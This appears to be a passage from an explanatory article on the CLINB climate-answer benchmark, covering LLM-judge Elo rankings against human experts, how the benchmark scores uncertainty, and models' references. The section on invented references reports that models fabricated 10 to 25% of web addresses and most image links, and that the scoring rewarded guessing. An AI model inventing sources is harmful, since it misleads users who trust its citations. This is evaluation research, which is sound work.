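The judge was also Gemini 2.5 Pro. It compared two answers at a time, using the marking scheme and the results of a check of each answer's links. It repeated each comparison several times and in both orders, because such judges can favour whichever answer comes first. The researchers converted the wins into Elo scores, which are also used to rank chess players.

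The younger experts also compared the answers of the top five systems. The senior scientists then examined 72 of the comparisons on which these experts and the automatic judge disagreed. "Human–AI answers" are the best answers that people wrote with Gemini 2.5 Flash.

| System | Automatic judge | Younger experts | Senior scientists |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 1150 | 906 | 1040 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 1135 | 1115 | 1149 |
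| OpenAI o3 | 1018 | 950 | 959 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 969 | 1015 | 943 |
| Human–AI answers | 945 | 1015 | 910 |

On the usual Elo scale, the automatic judge's scores imply that GPT-5 would beat the human–AI answers about 76% of the time, while the younger experts' scores imply only about 35%. Huebscher and colleagues favor the judge's result because the senior scientists also preferred GPT-5. They suspect that the younger experts had got used to Gemini's style while writing their own answers, whereas GPT-5 is terser and uses more mathematical notation.

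That may be right, but the senior scientists' scores have margins of error of more than 100 points. The scientists had also edited the marking schemes the judge used, so their agreement with the judge is not fully independent. Claude Opus 4.1 is the safest choice for first place because it was first or a close second with all three.

The researchers conclude that the leading models matched or exceeded people with PhD-level knowledge. However, those people had limited time and started from drafts by a weaker model. Motivation also seems to have mattered, since the workshop leaders searched for more evidence and edited more than the experts did, and the experts rated the workshop leaders' answers above their own group's.

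#### Whether the answers admitted doubt

CLINB's questions could test how models express uncertainty more fully than its scoring does. Under the general guidelines, answers should express an appropriate degree of uncertainty, but the judge doesn't score this for every question. The five criteria it always scores are tone, accuracy, specificity, completeness and sources. Some questions have their own criterion for uncertainty. For a question about the best data for assessing climate risk, an answer that presents everything as perfectly known can get at most 4 out of 10 on that criterion.

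On that question, the automatic judge preferred a human–AI answer, partly because it discussed the uncertainties more fully. The senior scientists preferred a model's answer because it was clearer and better presented. Even experts may favor a clear answer over one that explains the uncertainties, which gives developers little reason to train models to include caveats.

The models' ranking was similar for open questions and for questions with established answers. The scores only compare answers with each other, so an answer that presents a debated claim as settled can still win if the other answer does the same. The similar ranking therefore doesn't show that the models' answers identified which questions were open.

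The test also leaves little room for clarifying questions. Each model gives a single reply and has instructions to interpret an ambiguous question as one about climate change. That instruction wouldn't help with "Is global warming reversible?", which is already about climate change but still ambiguous. A model that asked whether the user meant temperature or sea level would probably score badly.

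#### Invented references

The models' references were much less reliable than their explanations. Depending on the model, about 10 to 25% of the references had web addresses that didn't exist. OpenAI's o3 had the highest share, and Claude Opus 4.1 did best on both the number and the validity of its references. When the instructions required images, 50 to 80% of the image links were invented.

Huebscher and colleagues ran the models without search, although the instructions required the models to do the necessary research and give a valid link for every source. The models therefore had to write web addresses from memory. A model can't work out one address from others, so errors are to be expected. An honest reply could have named the studies and included a note that the model couldn't check the links.

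The scoring gave the models little reason to do that. The judge is instructed to treat a claim without a valid reference as missing from the answer, whether the link is invented or absent. A model that is unsure of a web address can therefore gain by guessing, as on a test that doesn't penalise wrong answers. The judge can also take off points for invalid links, which reduces this incentive. In practice, the judge was sometimes lenient and often gave high marks to unsupported claims that matched the marking scheme.

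The range of 10 to 25% doesn't measure how many claims were false, because the automatic check tested only whether each source's address existed. A real study can be cited with a broken address, and the page at a working address may not support the claim. The check also couldn't read the content of up to half of the sources, for example because of a paywall.

An answer can be poor even when a source supports it. Bulian and colleagues checked whether Wikipedia passages supported GPT-4's main points and found that support had almost no correlation with raters' scores for accuracy (0.03) or uncertainty (0.002). Support also doesn't show whether an answer leaves something out. One answer, about when the public became aware of carbon dioxide's effect on the climate, was fully supported but scored only 1.6 for completeness.

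Models with search should invent fewer web addresses, because they can copy them from the pages they find. Huebscher and colleagues planned to test such systems next and to examine more closely whether the sources support the claims.
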